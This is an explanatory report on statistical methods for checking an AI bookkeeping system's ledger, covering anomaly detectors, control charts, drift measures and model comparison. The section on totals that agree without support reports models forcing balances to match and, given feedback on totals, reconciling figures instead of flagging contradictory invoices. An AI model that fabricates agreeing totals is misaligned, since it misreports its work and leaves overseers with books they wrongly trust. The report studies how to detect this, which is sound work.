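An AI accounting system normally copies amounts from documents, so their digits reflect the suppliers' prices. Whether the digits follow Benford's law matters for amounts the model makes up, such as an accrual without evidence or a figure it fills in when a scan is unreadable. No published study seems to have tested this.

The closest evidence concerns artificial datasets. *Can AI Invent Realistic Data* (2026), the Luxembourg School of Business's summary of research by one of its staff, describes asking a language model for 1,000 city populations, webpage visits or company figures at a time. Simple requests for realistic data often produced a plausible mix of many small values and a few very large ones, with power-law exponents of about 1.63 to 1.68. More forceful instructions about the shape of the data did not make it more realistic.

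Amounts can have a plausible mix of sizes without having the first digits that Benford's law predicts. If amounts from $1 upwards followed an exact power law, with density proportional to x^−1.65, 47% of them would begin with 1, compared with 30.1% under Benford's law. *Benford's Curse* (2025) links models' wrong digits to training text that follows the law, so in other circumstances invented amounts could pass the test. A normal digit pattern is therefore no evidence that the amounts are real.

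### Predicting an account's total

A trend test can catch some errors that leave every digit unchanged. The checker predicts an account's total from data that the accounting system did not produce, and investigates if the recorded total differs too much from the prediction. Auditors call this a substantive analytical procedure. Nigrini considers these procedures efficient because the data are fairly easy to obtain and the calculations are simple.

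Suppose the invented company's forklifts record their own running hours. The checker uses regression, which finds the line that best fits past data, on 24 earlier months and gets:

predicted monthly repairs = $50,000 + $15 × running hours

The forklifts ran for 40,000 hours in March, so the prediction is $650,000. Predictions from this formula are typically off by $40,000, which is one standard deviation. The checker investigates any gap above $80,000, or two standard deviations. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, this threshold will cause a false alarm in about 5% of months. It will detect a misstatement of $80,000 about half the time and one of $146,000 about 95% of the time.

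Suppose the correct figure for March is $672,000:

| What the AI system did | Recorded repairs | Gap from prediction | Investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted everything correctly | $672,000 | $22,000 above | No |
| Posted 420 repairs of $1,200 to equipment | $168,000 | $482,000 below | Yes |
| Made the same mistake, and also posted $490,000 of new forklifts to repairs | $658,000 | $8,000 above | No |

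The books in the last row contain $994,000 of errors, yet they fit the prediction better than the correct books. The two mistakes nearly cancel in the month's total, but the company's equipment list now includes 420 repairs and omits the forklifts it bought. If the company buys no forklifts in April, only the mistake with repairs will remain, and the total will be wrong as well as the list.

Offsetting errors are harder to see when the checker tests larger totals. A test of total operating costs would miss any amount that the system moved from repairs to rent. It would also need a typical prediction error of no more than $137,000, or 0.27%, to have a 95% chance of detecting a $500,000 misstatement in the month's $50 million with the same two-standard-deviation threshold. Predicting individual accounts is easier, but testing 50 of them would produce two or three false alarms in an ordinary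 month.

The prediction also has to be independent of the system's mistakes. Running hours come from the forklifts, so a bookkeeping error cannot affect them, but the 24 months of past repair costs come from the ledger. If the AI system had posted a quarter of all repairs to equipment throughout those months, the regression would predict similarly reduced costs. A checker can avoid this by fitting the line to months that people have checked and corrected.

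Even with clean data, a gap can have an innocent cause. The repair firm may have raised its prices, or the forklifts may be getting old. The checker needs invoices or other evidence to tell whether the gap comes from a misstatement, and the size of the gap is not an estimate of the misstatement.

### Journal entry tests and Isolation Forest

Outlier tests look for individual entries that differ from the rest. The traditional version is the journal entry test, a fixed rule that selects entries for an auditor to examine. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, tried four such rules on a computer-generated ledger:

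- the 1,000 largest amounts
- cash payments above €1,500
- entries made 10 or more days after the date on the document
- entries made at weekends or outside working hours

The ledger had 51,076 entries, including 573 anomalies that Gronewald and colleagues had planted. Together, the rules selected all 573 anomalies but also 10,019 normal entries. The rules were certain to select every anomaly, because the researchers had planted them only among entries that the rules would select.

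Some of these rules make little sense for an AI system. Software that posts entries at night and on Sundays will constantly trigger the working-hours rule. Many journal entry tests also depend on which employee made an entry, and that information is useless if one system makes every entry.

Isolation Forest, a widely used machine-learning method, needs no such rules. It repeatedly splits the data at random until every entry is alone, and entries that need few splits get a high anomaly score. Suppose one fictitious entry is for $600,000 and the rest are below $10,000. A random split between zero and $600,000 has a 98% chance of separating it immediately, while a $1,200 invoice would take many more splits to separate from others like it. The method builds many trees of random splits and averages the results, and it considers accounts, dates and users as well as amounts.

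On the synthetic ledger, Isolation Forest found 554 of the 573 anomalies, with 5,546 false alarms. When Gronewald and colleagues gave the model the results of the four rules as extra inputs, it found all 573, with 1,881 false alarms. The extra inputs were unusually helpful here because the rules had selected every anomaly.

### AuditCopilot

Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (*AuditCopilot*, 2025) tested whether language models could do better. They gave the models one journal entry at a time and asked whether it was anomalous and why. Their first test used 5,000 entries with 50 planted anomalies, from the synthetic ledger that Gronewald and colleagues introduced in 2024. The table shows the fixed rules, Isolation Forest and three of the six language models.

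| Method | Anomalies found (of 50) | False alarms | Published precision | Precision for anomalies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 50 | 942 | 0.53 | 5% |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | 0.61 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 0.55 | 10% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 0.71 | 42% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 0.90 | 80% |

Precision is the share of a method's flags that are right. The rules flagged 992 entries to find 50 anomalies, so their precision for anomalies is 5%. The published 0.53 matches the average of that 5% and the 100% precision for entries the rules passed as normal. Almost any method scores close to 100% on the normal entries, because 99% of the ledger is normal. The last column is the relevant one for an auditor who has to work through the flagged entries.

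Mistral 8B still did much better than the rules, but its result may reveal little about the model's judgment. The prompt listed the rules each entry had triggered and instructed the model to report an anomaly only if there were at least two. A spreadsheet could apply that instruction. If all six models had followed it correctly, they would have flagged the same entries, but their false alarms ranged from 12 to 711. Kadir and colleagues don't report how well the two-rule threshold would have performed by itself.

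They also tested 5,000 transactions from a real, anonymised ledger. These had no reference answers, so the researchers used journal entry tests to label 329 of them as anomalies. The prompt for this ledger contained summary statistics, such as the average amount, and Isolation Forest's result and score for the transaction. Isolation Forest alone found 315 of the 329 anomalies and raised 719 false alarms.

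| Model | With Isolation Forest results | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 256 found, 32 false alarms | 311 found, 1,973 false alarms |
| Gemma 2B | 323 found, 740 false alarms | 259 found, 543 false alarms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 282 found, 1,369 false alarms | 267 found, 1,232 false alarms |
| Mistral 8B | 295 found, 468 false alarms | Not reported |

With the full prompt, Gemma 7B had a precision of 89% for anomalies alone. Kadir and colleagues' conclusion that the Isolation Forest results are crucial for precision holds for only one of the three models they compared. Gemma 2B and Llama had slightly fewer false alarms without them. The figures for Gemma 7B without the results add up to 5,300 transactions instead of 5,000, so that comparison is not exact. The summary statistics had a more consistent effect. When the researchers removed them along with the Isolation Forest results, the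 three models found only 23 to 112 of the anomalies.

A more serious problem is that the labels came from journal entry tests. The scores therefore measure how well a method agrees with those tests, which would themselves have scored 100%. An entry that was wrong but broke no rule was labelled normal, so flagging it counted as a false alarm.

### False alarms when errors are rare

A method's precision depends on how common errors are, which is known as the base-rate problem. In the synthetic test, Mistral 8B found 96% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged 0.24% of the normal entries. The rules found all the anomalies but wrongly flagged 19% of the normal entries. The next table applies these rates to the invented company's 100,000 entries.

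| Wrong entries | Rules: false alarms | Rules: precision | Mistral 8B: false alarms | Mistral 8B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 18,840 | 5% | 240 | 80% |
| 500 (0.5%) | 18,935 | 2.6% | 241 | 67% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 19,011 | 0.5% | 242 | 28% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all entries are correct in every row. As the AI accounting system improves, a growing share of the checker's time goes to correct entries. At the company's limit of 500 wrong entries, reviewing everything the rules flagged would take about 3,200 hours, compared with 120 hours for Mistral 8B's flags.

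The language model's figures are uncertain because they depend on only 12 false alarms among 4,950 normal entries. The 95% interval for 100,000 entries is roughly 125 to 420 false alarms. The figures also hold only if the AI system's mistakes are as recognisable as the planted anomalies, which were designed to be unusual.

### Unusual entries are not always wrong

Results on real ledgers are less encouraging. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five types of anomaly in four companies' ledgers, the largest with about 280,000 entries. They compared nine detectors by what an auditor would find in each detector's 100 top-ranked entries. They had altered 1.5% of entries, so 100 random picks would contain one or two anomalies. Isolation Forest's top 100 contained 3 to 11, depending on the ledger.

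Three other detectors each had 98 anomalies in their first 100 entries on the largest ledger. But at least 95 of the 98 were of one type, entries in an account that the company had never used before. An auditor who relied on one of these lists would have learned almost nothing about extreme amounts, unusual payment periods or odd combinations of accounts. A detector that scores each entry by its distance from similar ones found only about a third as many anomalies, but of more than one type.

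Detection also depended on how the researchers represented the data. When they changed the main account to a code that appeared nowhere else, several detectors caught the change, because each main account had its own column in the data. When they did the same to the contra account, on the other side of the entry, even the best detector placed at most 15% of these anomalies in its first 100 entries on any ledger. Most contra accounts had no column of their own, only a number for how often they occurred.

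Outlier detectors can also rank rare but legitimate entries above wrong ones. On a public synthetic ledger with 102,429 entries, 96 to 99 of the 100 entries ranked most anomalous by each of five detectors were legitimate transactions in seldom-used accounts. An AI system's repeated mistakes, by contrast, may look normal. The distance-based detector compares each entry with its fifth-nearest neighbour, so if six or more entries are identical in every field, the distance is zero and they get the lowest possible anomaly score. If an AI system wrongly posted 420 identical forklift repairs to equipment, all of them would get that score.

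Comparing related records can find errors that can't be seen in any single entry. The public ledger included 20 payments that the generator had matched to unrelated transactions. None of the nine detectors ranked more than 5% of these payments in its first 1,000 entries, and a model trained on labelled anomalies ranked none there. Gronewald and colleagues compared each payment with the transaction it was supposed to settle, counting differences in user, description and gross amount. This placed all 20 in the first 1,000. The result is partly due to the generator normally assigning the same user to an invoice and its payment, whereas real companies often separate the two jobs.

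Feedback from reviewers helped one detector find more anomalies, but hardly more types of anomaly. The researchers retrained it with the correct labels after every 25 entries. On the public ledger, the average number of anomalies in 100 reviewed entries rose from 40 to 68, but the average number of types rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. The reviewers had labelled only entries that the detector had already flagged as suspicious. A company that retrains an outlier test this way could add the labels from its random samples, which may include errors that the test has never flagged.

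## How are changes in accuracy detected from month to month?

A company can detect a change in accuracy by having people check a random sample of entries at regular intervals and comparing the number of errors with the usual number. The count varies by chance even when the system hasn't changed, so the company needs a rule for when to investigate a high count. It can also track measures that don't require knowing the correct answers, such as the share of entries in each account. These can show that the transactions have changed, but not whether the system still books them correctly.

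### Why a successful test expires

A test result applies only to the system, mix of transactions and accounting rules that were tested. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) separates feature drift, a change in the inputs, such as a new supplier's unfamiliar invoice layout, from concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the correct answers, such as a new accounting rule. For example, suppose that in April a company raises the price at which a purchase counts as equipment from $1,000 to $5,000. A $3,000 tool bought that month belongs in a different account from an identical tool bought in March, so the system's old answer is now wrong even though the invoices look the same.

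The system can also change, because someone edits the prompt or the provider updates or withdraws the language model. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) argues for continuous validation for this reason. The company may not notice a provider's change, because the release doesn't go through the company's own procedures for approving changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that whenever an agent's provider releases a new model version, the agent be suspended until it passes a new validation. This is safe but could be inconvenient during a month-end close.

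Some systems also repeat their own past errors because they use earlier entries to categorize new ones. QuickBooks, Intuit's bookkeeping software, takes in about 6.2 billion transactions a year. In *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks*, Dong, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2025) describe one of its methods, which finds similar transactions in a company's history and counts their categories as votes on the category of a new one. Suppose a simple version with equal votes posts a new repair firm's first ten invoices to equipment. If a bookkeeper corrects only the tenth, the vote on the eleventh is still nine to one for equipment. To change the result, the bookkeeper has to correct most of the older entries as well.

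A model's accuracy can also fall when the model itself hasn't changed. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) tracked a model with fixed coefficients that classified financial customers. Its error rate rose over time, which the paper attributes to changes in the customers. A more complex model was at first more accurate than a simple one, but its advantage faded. There seems to be no comparable published record for AI bookkeeping at a working company. The closest is AccountingBench, the experiment in which accuracy fell over a year of a real company's books.

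### A control chart for weekly errors

Suppose supplier invoices make up 40,000 of the invented company's 100,000 monthly entries, and the AI system normally gets 1% of them wrong. That is 400 errors a month. The 0.5% limit allows 500 errors across all entries, so the other 60,000 entries can contain no more than 100. Each week a reviewer checks 500 random invoices, which takes about 83 hours, and plots the number of errors on a control chart.

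The chart has a central line at the expected number of errors, 500 × 0.01 = 5. SAS's *NPCHART Statement*, the documentation for a statistics program, calls this an np chart. The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations above the line:

5 + 3 × √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 11.7

The alarm comes at 12 errors. The average wait for an alarm, in weeks, is 1 divided by the chance of an alarm in any given week.

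| True error rate | Expected errors a week | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 5 | 0.5% | about 190 weeks |
| 1.5% | 7.5 | 8% | 13 weeks |
| 2% | 10 | 30% | 3.3 weeks |
| 3% | 15 | 82% | 1.2 weeks |

In the first row every alarm is false. The Poisson approximation that many textbooks use gives a wait of 183 weeks for that row. The chart detects a doubling of the error rate quickly, but it would take three months on average to detect a rise to 1.5%. In that time the system would make about 600 more errors than normal.

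These figures are correct only if the company knows its normal error rate. If it estimated the 1% from ten weeks of samples that contained 50 errors in 5,000 invoices, the true rate could be between about 0.7% and 1.3%. At 1.3%, the chart would raise an alarm about every 30 weeks even if the system had not changed.

A change of reviewer can also look like a change in accuracy. If a reviewer who catches 60% of errors is replaced by one who catches 90%, the reported error rate rises by half. *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* (2022) adjusts the chart for reviewers' mistakes, but the company has to know how often each reviewer makes them. It can measure this by planting known errors, as it would for a single sample.

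### Cumulative sums

The control chart looks at each week separately, so it ignores the pattern when several weeks in a row are slightly bad. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess errors:

new total = previous total + errors this week − k, or zero if the result is negative

The reference value k lies between the normal count and the count the company wants to detect. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives results for a process with four expected errors per sample, as the company would have if it checked 400 invoices a week and 1% had errors. For a rise from four errors to six, or from 1% to 1.5%, the chapter's formula gives k = (6 − 4) / ln(6/4) = 4.9, which rounds to 5. The alarm comes when the total reaches 10.

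| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

The CUSUM gives an alarm in week 8, although no single week looks extreme. At the normal error rate, an average week has one error fewer than k, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 1.5%, an average week has one error more than k, so the total tends to climb until it sets off the alarm.

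The next table compares how many weeks, on average, this CUSUM and an ordinary count chart take to give an alarm. The count chart gives an alarm at 11 errors. The chapter reports these averages for different expected error counts, which correspond to these error rates in samples of 400.

| True error rate | Count chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 352 | 422 |
| 1.25% | 73 | 30 |
| 1.5% | 23 | 10 |
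| 1.75% | 10 | 6 |
| 2.5% | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small, lasting rises much sooner than the count chart and gives fewer false alarms. The count chart detects large jumps slightly sooner, so quality engineers often run both, although together they give more false alarms than either would alone.

The running total also helps to date the change. It was last at zero in week 2, so the company should look for something that happened around week 3, such as a new prompt, and recheck the entries posted since then. The reviewer found 41 errors in the 2,400 invoices from weeks 3 to 8, or 1.7%. That estimate probably exaggerates the rise, because an alarm is more likely when the samples happen to contain more errors than usual.

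A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this with CUSUM charts on models that predict disease risk, in 48 simulated runs with a planted change. When the threshold doubled from four to eight standard deviations, false alarms fell from 59 to 11, but the charts detected the change in 38 runs instead of 41. The median delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods.

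The company may also check fewer invoices in some weeks, such as during holidays. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) recommends adjusting the chart's limits for such changes to keep the chance of a false alarm constant. Calculating these limits usually requires simulation. The paper's chart tracks whether a classifier's stated probabilities are still accurate. If the classifier gives each of its answers for a large group of invoices a 91% probability of being right, about 91% of them should be right.

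### Drift in inputs and accounts

A computer can also compare the whole ledger with earlier months. A common measure, borrowed from credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). For account shares, it is

PSI = sum over all accounts of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) quotes the usual rule of thumb that a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one.

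Suppose the invented company ships more of its goods, and freight invoices rise from 10% to 30% of all entries while the other accounts keep their relative sizes. The PSI is then 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.1) − 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.27, which counts as a substantial change even if the system books every invoice correctly.

Now suppose the mix of transactions stays the same, but the system wrongly posts 420 of the month's 1,000 repairs to the equipment account, which normally has 500 entries. Repairs fall from 1% to 0.58% of the ledger and equipment rises from 0.5% to 0.92%. The PSI is 0.005, far below the first threshold, even though recorded costs are $504,000 too low.

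The statisticians Yurdakul and Naranjo argue for replacing the rule of thumb with a statistical threshold that depends on the number of entries. With 50 accounts and 100,000 entries in each month, the threshold would be about 0.0013. The misposted repairs would push the PSI above that, but so would many harmless changes. Looking at each account separately is more useful here, since a jump in equipment from 500 entries to 920 is obvious. It also avoids a problem with the PSI, which becomes infinite if an account has entries in one month and none in the other.

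If difficult entries become more common, as in the earlier example, the error rate rises even though the system handles each kind of entry as well as before. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) states that a change in the share of each class does not normally affect accuracy, but that holds only if the system is about equally accurate on every class.

Errors can also move between groups without changing the total much. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a simulated fraud classifier whose overall share of declined transactions rose from 12.4% to 13.0%, and the monitor on that share gave no alarm. Meanwhile, the share of legitimate transactions wrongly declined rose from 11.2% to 25.4% in one customer segment and fell to 5.3% in another.

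Some companies track the model's confidence, which may fall when unfamiliar documents arrive. It would probably not fall after the change in the equipment rule, because the invoices look the same as before. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, most performance monitoring relies on correct answers and uses substitutes when those are missing. The company can best use a drift alarm to decide where to draw extra random samples. If freight has tripled, a reviewer can check a few hundred freight invoices to find out whether the system still books them correctly.

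### Replacing the model

Suppose the error rate on supplier invoices has risen to 2%, and the vendor offers a new version of the model. The company runs both versions on the same 10,000 recent invoices. Both have to start from the ledger as it stood before those invoices were entered, or the new version may copy the old version's answers from earlier entries.

The versions choose the same account for 9,850 invoices and different accounts for 150. People judge the 150 without knowing which version gave which answer, which takes about 25 hours instead of the 1,667 hours needed for all 10,000. They find that:

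- only the new version is right on 90
- only the old version is right on 50
- both are wrong, in different ways, on 10

McNemar's test asks whether the split between 90 and 50 could be chance. If the versions were equally accurate, the 140 invoices on which exactly one is right should divide about evenly. The statistic is

(90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 11.4

If the two versions were equally accurate, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach the observed 11.4 about once in 1,000 comparisons. The new version is therefore very probably better. Its advantage is 40 invoices in 10,000, or 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

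The comparison cannot reveal invoices that both versions post to the same wrong account. If the old version's error rate is 2%, it got about 200 of the 10,000 invoices wrong. Only 100 of those are among the disagreements, so the new version must have made the same mistakes on the other 100. Its total is then 50 + 10 + 100 = 160 errors, or 1.6%. The new version passes McNemar's test easily, but its error rate is still well above the system's earlier 1%. To measure the shared errors directly, the company has to sample the invoices on which the versions agree. A random sample of 600 would contain about six shared errors.

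A better overall result can also hide a decline in one account. If 30 of the 140 decisive invoices are for repairs, and the old version alone is right on 25 of them, McNemar's statistic for repairs is (25 − 5)² / 30 = 13.3 in favour of the old version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends sorting test cases into risk categories, each with its own threshold, before adopting a new model, and running each case several times.

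The repeat runs are useful because the change of version may not have caused all the disagreements. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, gave five models identical financial tasks 16 times under each set of conditions. With the randomness setting at zero, two small models always produced the same text, while GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time. Their measure counts any rewording as a difference, so it exaggerates how often the chosen account would change. The company can get a more relevant figure by running the old version twice on the 10,000 invoices. If the two runs choose different accounts for 60 of them, much of the disagreement between versions is probably noise, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

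The company should watch the first weeks after a replacement more closely, which it can do by starting the CUSUM halfway to its threshold. In the textbook's figures for samples with four expected errors, this shortens the average wait to detect a 1.5% error rate from 9.7 weeks to 6.1. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, about one every 398 weeks instead of one every 422.

### Twelve tests a year

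A company that prefers a separate test each month to a control chart will get more false alarms than it may expect. At the 5% level, each test has a 95% chance of staying silent when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests. With 12 tests, each uses a level of 0.42%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%. However, the stricter level makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the reviewer checks 2,000 invoices a month and normally finds 20 errors, a rate of 1%. An alarm at 29 errors meets the 5% level and has about a 60% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5% in the first month. The stricter level requires 34 errors, which lowers the chance to about 26%.

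Control charts account for repeated checks differently, by setting the average time between false alarms in advance. The weekly chart with a limit of 12 errors still has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, but the company knows this when it chooses the limit. A confidence sequence, the kind of interval used in risk-limiting audits, stays valid however often the checker looks at the results.

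The company can also check an alarm by drawing a fresh sample from the same month. If both samples have to fail a test at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year. The checker should judge the second sample on its own, because it is drawn only when the first has unusually many errors, and combining the two would overstate the error rate. Requiring a second failure can miss a small but real rise in errors. It also takes time, so the company should investigate any serious error in the first sample without waiting for the second.

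## Which errors can pass every output test?

A company can draw its samples correctly, find no errors and still have wrong books. This can happen in four ways: the system never recorded a transaction, the reference answer came from the same faulty document or model as the entry, the error is rare but large, or the system made totals agree without supporting evidence. Each of these problems has only a partial remedy.

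### Missing transactions

Suppose the invented company's system skips 600 supplier invoices in March, worth $600,000 in total. If the 100,000 entries it did post are all correct, a sample of them will contain no errors. A second model that scores ledger entries can't flag the skipped invoices either, because they have no entries to score. March's recorded costs and debts would be $600,000 too low, which is more than the company tolerates.

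*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing journal entries and a balance sheet from bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts for made-up businesses. In 480 of these bundles, Gemini 3 Flash left out 1,033 entries but chose the wrong account for 85. Grok-4.3 submitted 40% of the expected entries, yet its balance sheets largely matched the entries it did submit. Consistent totals are therefore no evidence that the books are complete, though newer models may omit fewer entries.

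To find missing entries, the checker has to sample from records that exist whether or not the system posted the transaction. The PCAOB's AS 2315 suggests sampling later cash payments to find unrecorded purchases, and shipping documents to find unrecorded sales. The invented company could sample delivery notes from March and bank payments from April and May. For each record that relates to a March purchase, the checker looks for the entry in March's ledger.

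The sample sizes are the same as before. If 598 random delivery notes all have a matching ledger entry, the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of the notes lack one. This claim covers only delivery notes, so the company still needs its ordinary sample of ledger entries.

Bank payments can also reveal invoices that the system recorded at too low an amount. A monetary unit sample of the ledger is unlikely to include a $10,000 invoice recorded as $1,000. If the company paid the full amount, a monetary unit sample of the bank payments is ten times as likely to include that payment.

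Each of these records covers only some transactions. A bank statement shows nothing until the company pays, and if the AI system pays only the invoices it has posted, a skipped invoice may stay unpaid until the supplier complains. Delivery notes cover goods, but a service such as a forklift repair may not have one. For services, the checker can ask suppliers how much the company owes them. Choosing these suppliers by how much the company usually buys from them is better than choosing them by the debt in the ledger, because a supplier whose invoices are all missing has a recorded balance of zero. None of these checks will find a purchase that left no record anywhere.

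### Circular evidence

Suppose the repair firm agreed to charge $1,200 but mistakenly billed $2,100. The AI system posts $2,100, and a reviewer who opens the invoice sees that the amounts match. The review relies on the same incorrect invoice as the entry, so it can't reveal the error, but comparing the invoice with the agreed price would.

Checking every item doesn't catch an error that is also in the records used for comparison. Vasudevan and Natarajan (2026), in *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence*, used a model to read 500 credit card statements and compared the balances, due dates and minimum payments with internal records. They found six mismatches, all real, and claim that testing the whole population eliminates sampling risk, which is true for whether the statements match the records. But if a balance in the records is wrong and the statement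 repeats it, the two will match. This is part of the nonsampling risk that AS 2315 describes, and it remains even if the auditor checks every transaction.

Reviewers should also be careful with documents that the system cites. In *AI Output*, a blog post for internal auditors, Hom (2026) recommends asking an AI tool for its sources and opening them, which exposes any that don't exist, but a real document can still be the wrong one. In a subset of the *FinBalance* tests, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents in 52% of the cases where it had the right account and amount, and stronger instructions about citations lowered this by only 1.4 percentage points. A reviewer should therefore search for the evidence independently, for example by supplier and date. Hom also sometimes compares answers from several AI tools, but this is a weaker check because models tend to share errors.

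The best way to catch these errors is with evidence from outside the system, such as a statement directly from the bank or a customer's confirmation of what it owes, though such evidence can also miss errors. Caster, Massey and Wright (2000), in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, cite five studies of customer confirmations in which researchers planted equal numbers of overstatements and understatements. In all five, the confirmations caught more of the overstatements. Customers probably have more reason to object to a balance that is too high than to one that is too low.

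An outsider may also be unable to determine how a payment should be recorded. The bank can confirm that the company paid the repair firm $1,200, but not whether the work was a repair or an upgrade that belongs in the equipment account. A qualified person needs a description of the work to decide that.

### Rare but large errors

A random sample of entries will almost certainly miss the single fictitious $600,000 entry from the earlier examples. Under AS 2315, auditors should consider examining every item whose potential misstatement could by itself reach the tolerable misstatement. For the invented company, that means checking at most 100 entries of $500,000 or more among its $50 million of monthly entries, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. Some will take much longer, because large entries often depend on contract terms or valuations.

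The main limit is that an entry's recorded amount can be much smaller than its potential misstatement. If the system records a $600,000 purchase as $60,000, the entry is far below the cutoff, and a sample of 300 dollars has only a 36% chance of selecting it. The checker should therefore also trace the largest contracts, purchase orders and bank payments to the ledger.

One wrong decision can also affect several medium-sized entries. Ten invoices of $60,000 for the same building project add up to $600,000, but none reaches the cutoff. A sample of 300 dollars would almost certainly include at least one of them. The company therefore needs to check all the large entries and sample the smaller ones, and it should group entries by contract when it looks for large items.

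### Totals that agree without support

If a company rewards its AI system for making totals agree, either in training or when choosing between versions, the system may make them agree without supporting evidence. The models in AccountingBench sometimes forced balances to match in this way.

An experiment by Tumpati and colleagues shows how even feedback about totals can have this effect. Their software calculated the balance sheet implied by a model's journal entries, showed the model where its reported balance sheet differed without giving the correct figures, and let it revise its answer once. For the three models they tested this way, the share of reported balance sheets that were exactly right rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

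Some bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose total was wrong. The right response was to identify the contradiction and leave the balance sheet blank. With the feedback, the rate of right responses fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Only 23 bundles contained a contradiction, so Gemini's drop was three bundles and could be chance, while Claude's was 12. Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushed the models to reconcile the numbers instead of questioning the documents. The experiment involved no training, so it is only indirect evidence of what a reward would do.

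The company can reduce the incentive by accepting an unresolved difference as a valid result. It should also choose its sample after the system has posted the entries, because entries marked for review beforehand may get extra attention and no longer represent the rest. The reviewer then judges each entry by its supporting documents, such as an invoice or contract, without considering whether the account's totals match.

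Sometimes the reviewer can't find any documents supporting an entry. Under AS 2315, the auditor may leave such an item unexamined only if treating it as misstated would not change the conclusion. Suppose one of the 300 selections in a monetary unit sample has no documents and the rest are correct. Treating that entry as completely wrong gives a Stringer bound of 4.744 times the $166,667 sampling interval, or about $791,000. That exceeds the $500,000 limit, so the reviewer has to look for other evidence and can't drop the entry from the sample.

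Checking the support for individual entries can also miss errors. Suppose the ledger omits a bank payment of $50,000 and lists another payment of $49,900 twice. The ledger and the bank then differ by only $100, and an unsupported entry of $100 makes them agree. A sample weighted by dollar amount is very unlikely to select such a small entry, and a reviewer who sees it may consider it trivial. To find the two large errors, the checker has to match the ledger's payments to the bank's one by one.

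### Planting errors to test the reviewers

These remedies depend on reviewers recognising errors. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) reports that reviewers of auditors' working papers rarely find more than half of the errors that researchers plant. In one study, industry specialists found 75% of the errors common in their industry. Managers tend to find more errors of judgment than the senior auditors below them, who are better at finding mechanical errors.

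The company should plant errors for its own reviewers in a test copy of the ledger, so that none reach the real books. To test the search for missing transactions, it can delete entries from the copy and keep the delivery notes. Suppose it plants 60 errors, and the reviewers find 45 of them along with 90 real ones:

- share of planted errors found = 45 / 60 = 75%
- estimated number of real errors = 90 / 0.75 = 120

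The reviewers have therefore missed about 30 real errors. With only 60 planted errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 62% to 85%, so the total number of real errors could be from about 106 to 145.

Harlan Mills developed this method for software testing in 1972. It assumes that reviewers are equally likely to find planted and real errors, as *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) points out. If real errors are harder to find, the detection rate for planted errors is too high for real ones, and the estimated number of real errors is too low.

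Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, tested two checking tools on 97 errors that students had made by accident. The tools usefully flagged at most five. By contrast, in an earlier study that they describe, the best tool found 84% of 17 errors planted in a spreadsheet. The two studies used different tools, so the comparison is loose.

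People found 56% of the accidental errors, which is within the usual range for planted ones. They found 69% of the errors in which a student had the right plan but carried it out wrongly, but only 48% of those in which the plan itself was wrong. Suppose the company's reviewers find each type at the same rate. The company plants only swapped digits, but the AI system's real errors come from applying the wrong accounting rule. If the reviewers find 90 real errors, the company will estimate a total of 90 / 0.69, or about 130. The true total would be about 90 / 0.48, or 188.

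Planting copies of real errors from earlier months, in the proportions in which they occurred, helps. But somebody found those errors, so they may be easier to find than the ones that remain. Caster and colleagues raise the same doubt about research on accounting errors, which mostly relies on errors that auditors detected. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) notes a similar difficulty in AI research, where it would be hard to plant faults in an image-recognition model that are as difficult to detect as its real ones.

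### Comparing two reviewers

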